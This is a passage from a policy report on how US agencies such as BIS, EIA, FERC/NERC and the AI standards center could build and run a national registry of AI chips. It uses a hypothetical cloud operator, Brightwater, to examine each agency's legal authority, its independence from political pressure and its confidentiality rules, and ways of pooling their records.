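Section 215 avoids some of this dispute because it covers users of the bulk system regardless of who sells them electricity. The operator of a 60 MW data center on a high-voltage line would struggle to argue that it is not a user. But the section excludes local distribution, which probably rules out the building in Dayton, and any standard must serve the reliable operation of the grid.

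NERC could argue that a reliability standard can require a count of AI chips, because the number of chips in a training run affects how large a swing in demand the grid must absorb. At 1.4 kilowatts each, Brightwater's 4,096 chips could change demand by up to 5.7 MW within seconds, and a cluster of 100,000 could change it by up to 140 MW.

But a grid engineer needs to know the size and speed of a power swing, and the operator can measure both at the meter. Once NERC has those figures, a chip count adds little. Serial numbers, the name of a leasing company and the date of a sale do not affect voltage. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A requirement to list the main types of equipment might survive a challenge, because different power supplies respond differently to a fault, but a requirement to submit a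 full registry entry probably would not.

EIA has a better claim to ask about chips. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 requires businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to provide information on request, with no minimum voltage or reliability test. The number of AI servers a site runs helps explain its energy consumption, so EIA could defend asking for it as energy information. But the penalties are small for this industry, and a statistical agency can do little about suspicious answers.

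### The institute and the voluntary framework

CAISSI has no comparable statute. Its nearest source of authority is the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several departments to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

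The order gives the center a modest role. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The order does not address chips or clusters, and under section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

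A developer can refuse to take part without breaking the law. The order sets no penalty for refusing, and a president could hardly have added one by decree. Just Security argues that the order cites no statute that could support compulsory review, and that courts would have blocked an attempt to require it.

In practice, developers that refuse could still face consequences. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, and Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". It also reports that the administration finalized the terms in August without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell what developers have agreed to.

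The threat comes from BIS, so CAISSI would have to rely on BIS to make it. That might work for models, because the two are in the same department and Kessler told the committee that the center, not BIS, assesses the risks of frontier models. It would be much less useful for chips. BIS can delay a developer's plan to release its model worldwide, but Brightwater's chips are staying in Dayton, so BIS has no export to delay.

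### An operator that declines to register

Suppose the government announces a national compute registry without new legislation and asks Brightwater, which has never exported a chip, to register its 4,096 H100s. Brightwater could return the form blank without committing an offense, because no current law requires it to register.

CAISI could write again, offer a meeting and explain how it would protect the data. If Brightwater still said no, the center could only tell other agencies.

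NERC could not yet act either, because FERC has not approved the rules for registering data centers. Even after approval, the Dayton site would be too small to register. If Brightwater ran a 60 MW site on a high-voltage line, NERC could register the company without its consent, and FERC could fine it for ignoring the standards. NERC would then get the electrical data it needs, but it would not get a list of chips.

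Once its data center survey is approved, probably in 2027, EIA could require Brightwater to answer questions about its servers and fine it for not replying. But EIA would be collecting the answers for statistics, so an inspector from another agency might not be able to see them.

Under export law, BIS could question Nvidia, which already files reports with the bureau, and might learn that Corvid had bought the chips. It could investigate Brightwater if it had evidence that some of the chips had gone abroad, but a refusal to register is not such evidence. BIS could also send an "is informed" letter about Brightwater's foreign customers, if it has any, and see whether the company gives in before a court rules.

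BIS's best option is to use the Defense Production Act to send Brightwater a mandatory survey about its computing capacity. Nobody can be punished for ignoring a survey form that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office, but BIS already has a number for its surveys of industry. If Brightwater refused again, BIS could subpoena its purchase records, inspect the hall and ask the Justice Department to prosecute.

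Brightwater would reply that a permanent register of chip ownership is not a study of the defense industry. BIS would probably win a dispute over a one-time count of the chips, but it would have a harder time defending a duty to report every later transfer. The maximum fine of $10,000 would not deter a company whose chips cost perhaps $100 million, although the possibility of a year in prison might deter its executives. If Congress has not renewed the act by December 11, BIS will not be able to send the survey until it does.

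## How independent each body is

A registry holder can have all the legal power it needs and still keep a bad register if someone with a stake in the numbers can influence it. That could be a president, a company that has to report, or another part of the same agency. Each calls for a different safeguard, so there are three kinds of independence to consider:

- Independence from political direction: whether elected officials or their appointees can tell the holder what to record, or dismiss its head over what it recorded.
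- Independence from the reporting companies: whether the holder relies on them for money, votes or cooperation.
- Independence from a competing mission: whether the holder has another job that would go more smoothly if the figures were higher or lower.

A body can have one kind of independence and lack another. For example, the president doesn't appoint NERC's trustees, but NERC's members elect them, and most of those members come from the electricity industry.

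### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known American attempt to remove a competing mission from a regulator was in nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners were responsible both for encouraging companies to build reactors and for making sure the reactors were safe. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, some of the commission's experts testified that its safety rules were too weak and that managers had discouraged them from saying so.

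Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave reactor development and nuclear weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This is why two American agencies share responsibility for accounting for nuclear material.

The split did not work perfectly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old agency's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited many of its staff. Counting chips requires less judgment than assessing reactor safety, but it still requires some. If an inspector finds ten fewer chips in Brightwater's hall than the books show, someone has to decide whether the gap is a clerical error.

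### Direction from the White House

CAISI, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, has had an unsettled year. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute, NIST, has since also served as acting director.

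In October the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). A week later, Reuters cited a news report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News carried on November 8, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had been asking why since August.

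The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would keep America ahead in the technology.

Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The story describes no case in which the White House changed a finding. The main concern for a registry is that the arrangement could easily change. The center has no statute, so the administration could redirect its staff without asking Congress, and nothing obliged the center to keep publishing.

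BIS has a firmer legal basis but no more protection from political direction. Its head is an under secretary of commerce whom the president can dismiss. When the bureau announced its November rule on chips in foreign data centers, it described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). Several departments normally review export rules, but it is unusual for an agency to announce that others wrote its rule. The bureau's January policy on H200 sales to China likewise followed an announcement the president made five weeks earlier.

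A president is entitled to shape rules, which are policy, but not counts. The officials who kept the register would still be under the same chain of command. In August 2025 Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence. A national chip count could be just as unwelcome if, say, it showed during trade talks with China that many exported chips had disappeared.

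### What still protects FERC

Congress designed FERC to resist this kind of pressure. Its founding statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, provides for five commissioners with five-year terms, no more than three from the same party. They decide by majority vote and fall under the federal open-meetings law. FERC is part of the Department of Energy, but nobody elsewhere in the department can supervise or direct its staff. The statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

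The president has always had some influence over FERC. He chooses which commissioner is chair, and Trump named a new chair on his first day back in office. Staggered terms slow a change of majority but can't always prevent one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)*, one commissioner's early resignation in April 2025 gave Trump the chance to create a Republican majority.

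An executive order of February 18, 2025, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the White House more routine forms of control over independent agencies. They must submit significant regulations for White House review before publishing them. The White House budget office can stop them from spending money on particular activities, as far as the law allows. Each agency must also appoint a White House liaison and follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. Jenner & Block's *Recent Executive Actions on Agency Independence* confirms that the order covers FERC. If FERC kept a compute registry, the White House could therefore delay its reporting rules or block spending on inspections without firing anyone.

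On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court then removed the main legal protection, ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent agencies. A 5–4 decision on the same day preserved the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026).

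FERC was not a party to the case, but Mayer Brown (2026) concluded that the ruling "almost certainly" invalidates its commissioners' protection from removal too. Like the FTC, FERC sets binding rules and imposes penalties, so the ruling very likely applies to it. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics worry a president could also use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress created that commission in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion.

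The president soon used the power elsewhere. By July 9, all three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission had resigned or lost their jobs, according to *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission* (Gardenswartz, 2026). FERC does not appear to have had a similar purge. Commissioner David LaCerte, a Republican, argued that anyone who would compromise their integrity for fear of being fired probably didn't deserve the job. He may be right, but a president can also replace a commissioner who refuses to give in.

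FERC's limit of three members from one party protects its independence less than it seems to. The commission needs only three members for a quorum, so a president could fire the other two, leave their seats empty and have a working commission from a single party.

FERC's procedures are more durable. *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) explains that FERC must decide cases about what utilities and pipelines may charge solely on the evidence and arguments the parties present. FERC also bars private contacts with outsiders while a case is pending. Its chair, Laura Swett, said the ruling doesn't affect these restrictions because they come from due process requirements in another law. Mark Christie, a Republican former chair who agreed with the ruling, was less sure. He told Farah that the biggest danger is that lobbyists will go to the administration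 for the result they want instead of following the rules.

These restrictions would help most in disputes about one company. If Brightwater contested a fine for a false entry, FERC would have to decide on a record that Brightwater could read and a court could review. The restrictions would help less when FERC set the minimum size for registration, because the executive branch normally contributes to general rules. FERC would still be better protected than BIS or CAISI, but mainly because it must show its reasoning.

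Under the 1977 law that created EIA, its administrator does not need approval from anyone else in the Energy Department to collect or analyze information. Nor does the administrator need any other federal official to approve the substance of EIA's statistical reports before publication. The president can still fire the administrator. A registry statute could copy these approval rules, since they protect the work without limiting the president's choice of who runs the agency.

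### Dependence on the companies

CAISI depends heavily on the companies it tests, because they give it access voluntarily and could withdraw it. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. Such lobbying isn't improper, but it is awkward when the center supervises the company doing it. If the center kept a voluntary register and found that Brightwater was 300 chips short, Brightwater might not submit its next report if the center pressed the matter.

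Secrecy makes this dependence hard for outsiders to assess. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the safety process between the White House and AI companies remained confidential. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make safety standards mandatory and testing independent (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). If Congress made chip reports compulsory, that would remove most of the dependence, whichever body kept the register.

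NERC's ties to industry are part of its structure. It is a nonprofit corporation, and its voting pool, which includes companies, normally has to approve proposed standards by a two-thirds weighted majority before they go to the trustees. Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the grid's users, owners and operators but also to give them fair representation. NERC's decision in August to raise its registration threshold after public comments may well have been sensible for the grid, but the body that holds a register should not normally let companies that might have to report vote on who must do so.

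Many of the companies in NERC's process are utilities, though, and few of them own AI chips. A utility planning for a new data center benefits from accurate information about it, so its interests are closer to a registry holder's than to Brightwater's. This could change as data center companies register and take a larger part in the voting, but FERC would still make the final decision on any standard.

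BIS takes advice from committees of industry experts, but it can still punish large companies severely. In February 2026 it fined the American manufacturer Applied Materials about $252 million for illegally shipping chip-making equipment to China. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum. In June the German company Bosch, which had reported its own violations, agreed to pay $36 million, or half the value of its shipments to Huawei. The cases differ in other ways, so self-reporting may not explain the whole gap, but a registry holder would want to give companies the same incentive to admit mistakes.

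### Competing missions

BIS has the most serious conflict of mission. The Export Control Reform Act requires it to protect national security, but also to restrict exports only as far as necessary and after considering the effect on the economy. In its November announcement, the bureau promised to protect sensitive technology and promote worldwide adoption of American technology.

Foreign policy can also motivate BIS's licensing decisions. In July 2026 BIS announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive AI chips in that country without individual licenses. The bureau cited the country's support for American security interests and noted that it had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American data infrastructure. The deal may be justified, but each such exemption means BIS receives fewer license applications. If BIS relied on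 those applications for a register, easing sales would make the register less complete.

The federal government also takes a share of some sales. Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. That December, Trump announced that the government would take 25 percent from H200 sales. The White House put this into effect in January 2026 as a tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries. At the $30,000 price per chip assumed earlier, the government would collect $7.5 million on a sale of 1,000 H200s.

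If China bought all of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS had approved, at the same price and tariff rate, the government would receive about $6.6 billion, more than 20 times the enforcement budget that BIS requested. The real figure is probably far lower, because many approved chips may never have shipped. BIS doesn't keep the money, so the conflict of interest lies with the administration that directs it. The administration will still sometimes restrict sales, as it did with the November rule.

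The conflict could directly affect a register, because the January policy ties exports to China to domestic shipments. If a domestic register counted 40,000 H200s twice, Nvidia could export another 20,000. Nvidia would have no commercial reason to report the error, and an agency under pressure to approve sales would have little reason to look for it.

FERC's competing task is to connect data centers to the grid quickly, which was the aim of the Energy Secretary's 2025 directive. If data centers had to register their chips before receiving power, developers would press FERC to waive the requirement whenever it delayed a project. But FERC would gain nothing from an inaccurate chip count, so its conflict of interest is milder than BIS's.

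CAISSI is also supposed to help the industry it examines, as "Advancing Innovation" in its name suggests, so it might hesitate to recommend a low registration threshold that would burden small developers. EIA has the smallest conflict of interest, since its main job is to publish accurate energy figures.

### The case for political control

Some people would object that a compute registry should not be independent of elected officials at all. The locations of a country's AI chips are military information, at least for the largest clusters. Deciding whether to share them with an ally, or whether to confront a foreign government about smuggling, is foreign policy. An independent registrar could do serious damage by publishing evidence of smuggling the day before a summit, and voters could not remove that person.

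Chief Justice John Roberts argues in *Slaughter* that when officials use power badly, people should know whom to blame and whom to fire, and that spreading power among independent officials makes this harder. The Supreme Court adds that freedom from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. This concern applies to chip records too. In November, the chairman of a House committee, who is no less political than a president, released BIS's licensing records for China.

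This is a strong argument for letting elected officials decide how the government uses the register, but a much weaker one for letting them influence the count. A president deciding whether to restrict chip sales needs to know how many chips are missing, and will not find out if the register's staff expect to be punished for reporting a high number. Voters also can't hold a president responsible for results that the president's appointees have altered.

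The five tasks of a registry holder can be divided on this basis:

| Task | What elected officials should decide | What they should leave to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | Who must report, and above what size | Whether a company's report is complete |
| Checking them | The budget for inspections | Which sites to visit and what to conclude |
| Correcting the register | How companies can object | The entries and the history of changes |
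| Disclosing and withholding | Which agencies and countries may see entries | The content of scheduled totals |
| Preparing cases | Enforcement priorities and whether to prosecute | Which evidence goes in the file |

Checking and correcting the register need the most protection from interference, because outsiders would find it hard to detect there. They could more easily notice a new threshold or a decision not to prosecute. Disclosure is mostly a political matter, but the body that holds the register should publish national totals on fixed dates so that nobody can delay an embarrassing figure until after an election.

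*Slaughter* limits how Congress could provide this protection. The Supreme Court treated writing binding rules, imposing penalties and suing companies as executive powers. Its examples included deciding what documents companies must submit before a merger, which is similar to deciding what Brightwater must put in a registry entry. But the justices did not decide whether every office exercises executive power. They cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress legislate.

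Congress might therefore be able to give secure tenure to the head of an office that only checked the register and reported what it found. No court has approved such an office, and it could lose its protection if it also began to issue binding orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which already audits federal agencies for Congress, would be a safer choice. The president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. Each year, the GAO could compare a sample of entries with the chips in the racks, while BIS or another executive agency kept the register.

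Congress could also protect the register itself by requiring a permanent log of every change and making officials put any instruction about an entry in writing. FERC's statute has a useful model. When FERC sends comments on legislation to the White House budget office, it must send Congress a copy at the same time.

### What a foreign government would want to see

A foreign government would care less about who can fire the registrar, because it would probably assume that any American agency, even a legally independent one, would follow orders in a crisis. It might have further doubts if the White House office that now oversees AI policy kept the register, because the head of that office also leads American intelligence.

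Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must consider how independent nuclear facility operators are of the national accounting system when it decides how closely to inspect a country. The agreement does not require it to consider whether the accounting system is independent of the national government. The IAEA deals with any lack of independence from the government by taking its own measurements rather than trusting the national system's.

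A foreign partner could do something similar with a random sample. If a fraction *q* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the entries were false, inspectors who checked 60 would find at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. This works only if the foreign partner chooses the sample and the inspectors can count the chips themselves. It also helps if the registry holder first gives the partner a digital fingerprint of the register, a short code computed from the whole file. The code reveals no entries, but it would no longer match if someone changed the register after learning which sites the partner had chosen.

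Checking a sample of the register's entries can't reveal chips that were never registered. To look for those, a foreign government would want records that no American official controls. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so their production and shipping records would be a good place to start.

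## Whether the three bodies can pool their records

Suppose Brightwater, the cloud company in the specimen entry, also runs a larger site in Ohio that draws 60 MW from a high-voltage line. The manufacturer recorded selling 36,000 AI chips to the site, but Brightwater declares only 30,000. At roughly $25,000 each, the other 6,000 chips are worth about $150 million, so a registry holder would want to know where they are.

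### What each record misses

The electricity meter alone doesn't settle the disagreement, because the chip count it implies depends on how much power each chip draws. With an overhead factor of 1.2, 60 MW could run about 35,700 chips at 1.4 kW each, which almost matches the manufacturer's figure, or about 29,400 at 1.7 kW each, which almost matches Brightwater's.

Both values are realistic, since a site full of H100s needs about 1.4 kW per chip and a site with equal numbers of H100s and B200s needs about 1.7 kW. The table assumes every chip is an H100. The manufacturer could say which models it sold, but the overhead factor would still be uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* estimates that computing equipment accounts for roughly half or more of a data center's power demand, and cooling for much of the rest. The factor could therefore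 approach 2 at the least efficient sites.

| Overhead factor | H100s that 60 MW could run |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 35,700 |
| 1.43 | 30,000 |
| 2.0 | 21,400 |

Ordinary servers add to the uncertainty. At an overhead factor of 1.2, Brightwater's 30,000 declared H100s would need about 50 MW, and storage equipment could be using the other 10 MW.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's sales | 36,000 chips sold to the site | Returns, resales and deliveries to other addresses |
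| Operator's declaration | 30,000 chips on the site | Chips that the operator left out, by mistake or on purpose |
| Power use | 60 MW of demand | The number of chips, and any chips still in their boxes |

Most of the possible explanations are innocent. The last delivery may have arrived after the declaration date, or Brightwater may have returned faulty chips or moved some to Dayton. It may also have exported the 6,000 chips legally, in which case BIS's export filings might account for them. But Brightwater could also be running the chips in secret, or could have sold them to smugglers.

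Serial numbers would narrow the search much faster than a better power estimate would. If the manufacturer listed all 36,000 chips and Brightwater listed its 30,000, the register's holder would know which 6,000 to ask about. An inspector could then look for them in the racks and the storeroom.

### Who may compare the records

In this example, BIS would have the manufacturer's sales figures, EIA would have Brightwater's declaration from its proposed survey, and FERC would have the power figure through NERC's planned register. None of them has these records yet, and EIA's survey may never ask for a chip count. But the example is a good test of the law because each agency would hold its record under a different confidentiality rule.

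| Rule | What it permits | What it forbids | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Exchange among enforcement agencies, case-by-case sharing with other federal agencies, access for Congress and the GAO | Public release, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds it in the national interest | None in the clause itself |
| 2018 statistical confidentiality law | Statistical use, or other uses with the company's informed consent | Any other disclosure that identifies the company | Five years in prison, $250,000 or both |
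| FERC's critical infrastructure rules | Sharing with federal employees who sign an agreement, and with some others | Unauthorized disclosure | Dismissal or possible referral for prosecution |

BIS has the most freedom to share. The Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality clause, in *§ 4820. Enforcement* of the U.S. Code, covers license applications, required reports and evidence from investigations. Agencies that enforce export law must exchange this information when enforcement requires it. BIS may also share it with agencies that have no enforcement role, such as FERC or CAISI, but only case by case. BIS could presumably send FERC the 36,000 figure for an inquiry into one site, but a monthly file on every data center in the country would be harder to justify as case-by-case sharing.

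Congress has wider access. The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request any of this information, and the full committee can release confidential material if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The release of Nvidia's and AMD's licensing records in November gives companies reason to doubt that what they tell BIS will stay secret. The clause sets no penalty for an official who leaks, but a general criminal law on trade secrets provides for dismissal and up to a year in prison.

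Export law might not cover the Ohio sale, because the chips never left the country. If BIS learned of the sale through a Defense Production Act survey, that act's own secrecy rule would bar it from disclosing confidential answers unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the interest of national defense.

EIA could do very little with Brightwater's answer beyond adding it to a total. According to Voltgrid News, EIA plans to publish Form EIA-872 data only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The law's section of the U.S. Code, *Confidential Information Protection*, limits the use of data collected under a pledge of confidentiality to statistical purposes. Without Brightwater's informed consent, EIA could not give BIS the 30,000 figure, or even suggest that BIS visit the site.

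The law does not stop BIS from sending its sales figures to EIA. EIA's statisticians could compare them with the survey answers and publish, for example, that operators had declared 12 percent fewer chips than manufacturers had sold. A 2026 Federal Register notice describes a standard process for agencies, states and researchers to apply for access to confidential statistical data, so another agency might be able to do the analysis. A national error rate would help Congress judge the register's quality, but nobody could use it to find Brightwater's 6,000 chips.

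The registry holder could still ask Brightwater the same question on its own form, if it had the power to. EIA could also collect registry data itself, as long as it kept that data separate from its statistical surveys and announced beforehand that the answers might have other uses.

EIA already collects a lot of data without the stricter protection. *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing*, a paper by EIA employee Bournazian about interviews from 2015, reports that the statistical confidentiality law then covered only about 20 percent of the agency's survey data. EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) lists 11 surveys protected by that law in 2018. EIA is legally required to share company-level data from its other surveys with other federal agencies, including for law enforcement.

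Companies have objected to this sharing for decades. Justice Lewis Powell's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1981) noted that EIA made 27 energy companies respond to 7,200 requests for information. The Energy Department passed the data on request to other agencies, including the offices that enforced antitrust law.

Around 1990, the Justice Department asked EIA for data on individual firms while investigating alleged price-fixing by oil companies. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, EIA refused and the investigation closed without the data. In March 1991, however, the Justice Department concluded that the law required EIA to release company data to any federal agency that requested it for official use.

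If EIA ran the data center survey under those older rules, BIS could simply ask EIA for Brightwater's answer. The survey is still a proposal, so EIA could change its legal basis, but companies might then answer less candidly.

FERC's power figure would be much easier to obtain. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) protects specific engineering, design or vulnerability details that could help someone plan an attack. A facility's general location does not qualify on its own. A diagram of the substation serving the Ohio site would probably qualify, but the site's total demand might not. FERC would then handle the demand figure as ordinary commercial information.

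Even if the demand figure qualified for protection, a BIS employee could see it by signing an agreement to protect it as FERC does. FERC normally gives the submitting company at least five business days' notice before sharing protected information on its own initiative, but it can skip this notice for law enforcement. Members of the public who want access must show a need and sign a stricter agreement, such as FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025).

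BIS could thus lawfully combine the sales figure and the power figure. The two figures agree if every chip is an H100 and the overhead factor is 1.2. BIS would conclude that 36,000 chips were running in Ohio and would not learn that Brightwater had told another agency it had 30,000.

Congress could also make some of these figures public. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes a House bill from Representative Eugene Vindman that would have EIA publish information on data centers, including their ownership and energy use. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading information could be fined up to $1 million a day. Under that bill, anyone could look up the 60 MW figure, but the disclosures Edwards lists do not include chip counts.

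### Whether secrecy produces franker answers

Statisticians have long argued that companies answer more honestly when nobody can use the answers against them. Congress agreed, finding in the 2018 law that declining trust makes statistics less accurate and complete. In the example, Brightwater might tell EIA it had 36,000 chips, including 6,000 from a doubtful reseller, but leave those 6,000 out of a form that BIS could read. EIA's national total would then be more accurate than the register.

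The argument dates from the late 19th century, and officials have had to defend it even against their own departments. In the early 1900s, according to Anderson and Seltzer, the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the Census Bureau to show its manufacturing returns to the Bureau of Corporations, an investigative office in the same department. The census director refused because companies had answered under a pledge of secrecy, and the cabinet sided with the director. BIS and CAISI also share a department, but that alone would not entitle either to the other's records.

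The government has not always kept such promises. President Taft assured Americans in 1910 that their census answers could not harm them, but during the First World War, officials used the answers to investigate and prosecute draft dodgers. A company deciding what to tell EIA about its chips has to consider how a future government might use the information.

There is less evidence that companies think this way. EIA researchers contacted 243 energy companies in 2015 and interviewed the people who filled in the survey forms at 57 of them. Bournazian reports that 77 percent wanted confidentiality in order to stay competitive. Two-thirds did not know that EIA shared data with other federal departments. When interviewers asked about this sharing, 26 percent had concerns, most often that other departments might use the data for non-statistical purposes. A larger share, 39 percent, worried about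 sharing with university researchers.

These results suggest that most companies worry more about competitors seeing their records than about other agencies seeing them. If so, a registry holder could get honest answers from most operators by keeping entries out of public view, without promising to withhold them from investigators. But fewer than a quarter of the companies agreed to an interview, none were asked about AI chips, and the study did not check whether the answers were accurate. The minority who worry about enforcement could include the companies with the most to hide.

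### Four ways to connect the records

Congress could change any of these confidentiality rules, but it would first have to decide how to combine the records. Each of its four main options could reveal the 6,000-chip gap, but they differ in how quickly they would reveal it and how easily an agency could then ignore it.

**One holder, with duties on the others.** Congress could give one agency, such as BIS, the whole register and require manufacturers, operators and utilities to report to it. If sales reports were due within a week and utilities reported every month, BIS would see all three figures for the Ohio site within weeks. It could ask Brightwater for serial numbers and send an inspector. EIA's survey would remain separate unless Congress changed the statistical law, so Brightwater would fill in two forms. If it reported 36,000 to EIA and 30,000 to BIS, EIA could not share the higher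 figure, even though it would answer BIS's question. If BIS chose to overlook the gap, no other agency would have the records needed to notice it.

**A central record with separate feeds.** Each agency could instead collect the data it understands best and send it to a shared database. BIS would supply sales, NERC or the utilities power figures, and another agency operators' declarations. CAISI could advise on which clusters to include. The software would flag the 6,000-chip gap to several agencies as soon as the last of the three records arrived. The gap would then be harder to hide, but each agency might assume that another was dealing with it, so the law would have to name one to follow up. It would also have to specify who could correct which fields.

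A shared database also needs a common code for each site. The manufacturer's invoice might name a leasing company, the declaration would name Brightwater, and NERC's register might name the owner of the building. The agencies may also define a site differently. EIA's proposed survey covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling networks, according to 商傳媒, so one entry in its records might correspond to several in BIS's.

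The agencies could keep separate registers and agree to compare only selected fields, perhaps twice a year. To compare serial numbers without exchanging them, each agency would use the same secret key to turn every serial number into a code. A matching team would receive only the codes and would find 6,000 codes from the manufacturer that have no match in Brightwater's list. Serial numbers often run in sequence, so without a secret key, anyone who obtained the codes could encode every likely number and look for matches.

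The team would then give BIS the site and the size of the gap. It might also ask FERC whether the site drew enough power for 36,000 chips. The answer depends on the assumed power per chip (yes at 1.4 kW, no at 1.7 kW), so the agencies would have to agree on their assumptions beforehand. They would also need a tolerance, such as 1 percent, to avoid investigating every broken chip. The main weakness is delay, because chips that left Ohio the day after one comparison would go unnoticed for six months. EIA could not take part, because even flagging a single site would disclose information about that company.

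Congress could create a new body solely to run the register and give it its own confidentiality rule. The rule might let named agencies use entries for enforcement, keep them from the public, and punish leaks as severely as the statistical law does. Such a body could handle the Ohio case from the first report to the final inspection. But it would start without experienced staff, chip definitions or working relationships with manufacturers, and it would need the same sales and power data as any other holder. If the 6,000 chips disappeared in its first year, it would probably have to borrow investigators from BIS.

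### The US nuclear materials database

Two US agencies have used the same central record for decades. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System is the government's database of nuclear material in the country. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration runs it through a contractor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shares the cost. Companies pay for their own reporting.

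Commercial licensees and Energy Department sites report on the same forms, using a code for each reporting account. A licensee that transfers or receives a gram or more of plutonium or certain forms of uranium must report it. The shipper files by the end of the next working day, and the receiver files within ten days of delivery. Sites also report their inventories periodically, and the database staff compare them with the balances calculated from the shipments.

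If chips followed the same timetable, the manufacturer would report 36,000 chips shipped, Brightwater would report 30,000 received, and the gap would be visible within about two weeks of delivery. If Brightwater had received all 36,000 and later lost 6,000, the gap would appear only at the next inventory.

In the US database of nuclear material, a company can see the records of its own material but not its competitors'. Some data on defense material is classified. The database also produces the accounting reports that the United States sends to the IAEA, which leave out facilities with direct national security significance. A chip registry could similarly include military clusters without showing them to every agency or foreign partner that used it.

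The shared database has not prevented serious errors. In 2009, the Energy Department's inspector general examined nuclear material that the department had provided to American companies and institutions. At 15 of the 40 facilities reviewed, the department could not accurately account for the quantities and locations of some of the material. In some cases, officials had written off differences without investigating them. A chip database would need a rule that nobody could mark the Ohio gap as resolved without recording an explanation and the evidence for it.

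The nuclear agencies also have an easier legal task. Both collect the data to control the material, so neither has promised companies that it will use their reports only for statistics. The precedent supports a record shared by BIS, an operator registry and perhaps NERC, but it gives little support for adding EIA's survey data.

### A target for spies and thieves

The strongest objection to pooling is that one theft could expose all three bodies' records. A thief with the full register would know which buildings held thousands of chips worth $25,000 each and when deliveries were likely. A foreign intelligence service could see how computing capacity was spread across the country and, if the register included power records, which substations to attack.

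Hackers have stolen large central files from the US government before. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management discovered that they had taken records of background investigations, including the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. A register of AI chips would hold far less personal information, but hostile governments might want it at least as much.

To limit what a breach would reveal, one system could hold quantities and chip models under a site code, and a second could hold the address for each code. Someone who broke into only the first would learn that site 0417 had 30,000 chips but not where it was. This protection is weaker if the same administrators or contractor run both systems. It also ends whenever staff join the records to investigate a gap, so they should do that on an isolated machine and delete the joined copy afterwards.

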